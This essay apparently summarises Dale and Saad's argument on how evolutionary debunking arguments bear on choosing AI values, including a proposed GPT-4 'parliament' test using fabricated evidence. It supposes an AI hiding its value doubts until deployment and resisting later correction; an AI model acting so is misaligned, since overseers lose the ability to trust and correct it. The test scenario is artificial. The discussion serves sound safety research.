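Engineers who reject replication as a goal for an agent still have to choose another goal. Many technical proposals assume that AI systems should follow human preferences. Dale and Saad reply that some humans are sadists and that humanity's moral record is poor, so a machine that followed our preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

Dale and Saad think engineers also need to consider whether the evolutionary origins of some of our values give us reason to distrust them. Street's debunking argument concerns our values in general, but some philosophers apply the same reasoning only to particular ones, such as the wish for retribution or the conviction that humans matter more than other animals.

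Suppose engineers are building an agent to advise judges on prison sentences. Many people feel that criminals deserve to suffer even when their suffering helps no one. If people feel this way only because ancestors who took revenge were safer from attack, and would feel it whether or not it was justified, the engineers have less reason to build the feeling into the agent. They might give it less weight than deterrence, or leave it out.

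Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments can matter even if they are unsound, because they may reasonably change how confident we are in different moral views. They can also make us take seriously a view we had dismissed. Engineers who are 90 per cent sure that animals matter much less than people might drop to 60 per cent after learning how that belief could have evolved, and 60 per cent may be too low for a decision that affects billions of animals.

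Engineers can't avoid the issue just by asking people what they want, because people may want AI systems to take account of evidence about where values come from. If the engineers combine preferences by a vote, somebody has to decide who gets to vote. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible in our ancestral environment. That would cast doubt on a decision to exclude digital minds from the vote. The engineers could instead tell the agent to follow whatever moral theory is true, but choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement, and the most sweeping debunking arguments apply to it too.

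A capable AI system could also apply these arguments to its own values. It would know that humans had shaped those values, and that humans often influence one another's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad doubt that engineers could keep the arguments from it, since it would probably have access to the internet. Teaching it to accept some of them also has risks. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because the prejudice came from tribal instincts, it might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also hide its doubts until it was deployed, like a child from a strict religious home who waits until she has left to think hers through.

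Dale and Saad would rather have AI systems change their values too little than too much. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make an otherwise dangerous system safe. If a system keeps a mistaken value, people may be able to correct it later, provided the system lets them. This caution is sensible, although the animals or people who suffer from the mistaken value in the meantime would have good reason to object to the delay.

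To reduce the risk, Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They propose a small test with three copies of the language model GPT-4. One would reason as a utilitarian, one would hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and one would defend common-sense morality. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that people believe premature death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was fictional. One vote against would stop the killing. A member could vote against it without deciding where the belief came from, because the person would lose the rest of their life either way.

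If all three members voted to kill, that version of the parliament would be unsafe. Even a parliament that passed the test would be useful only where doing nothing is usually safer. Dale and Saad accept that this isn't true in combat or on a motorway, where a car may hit someone while it waits for three members to agree about braking.
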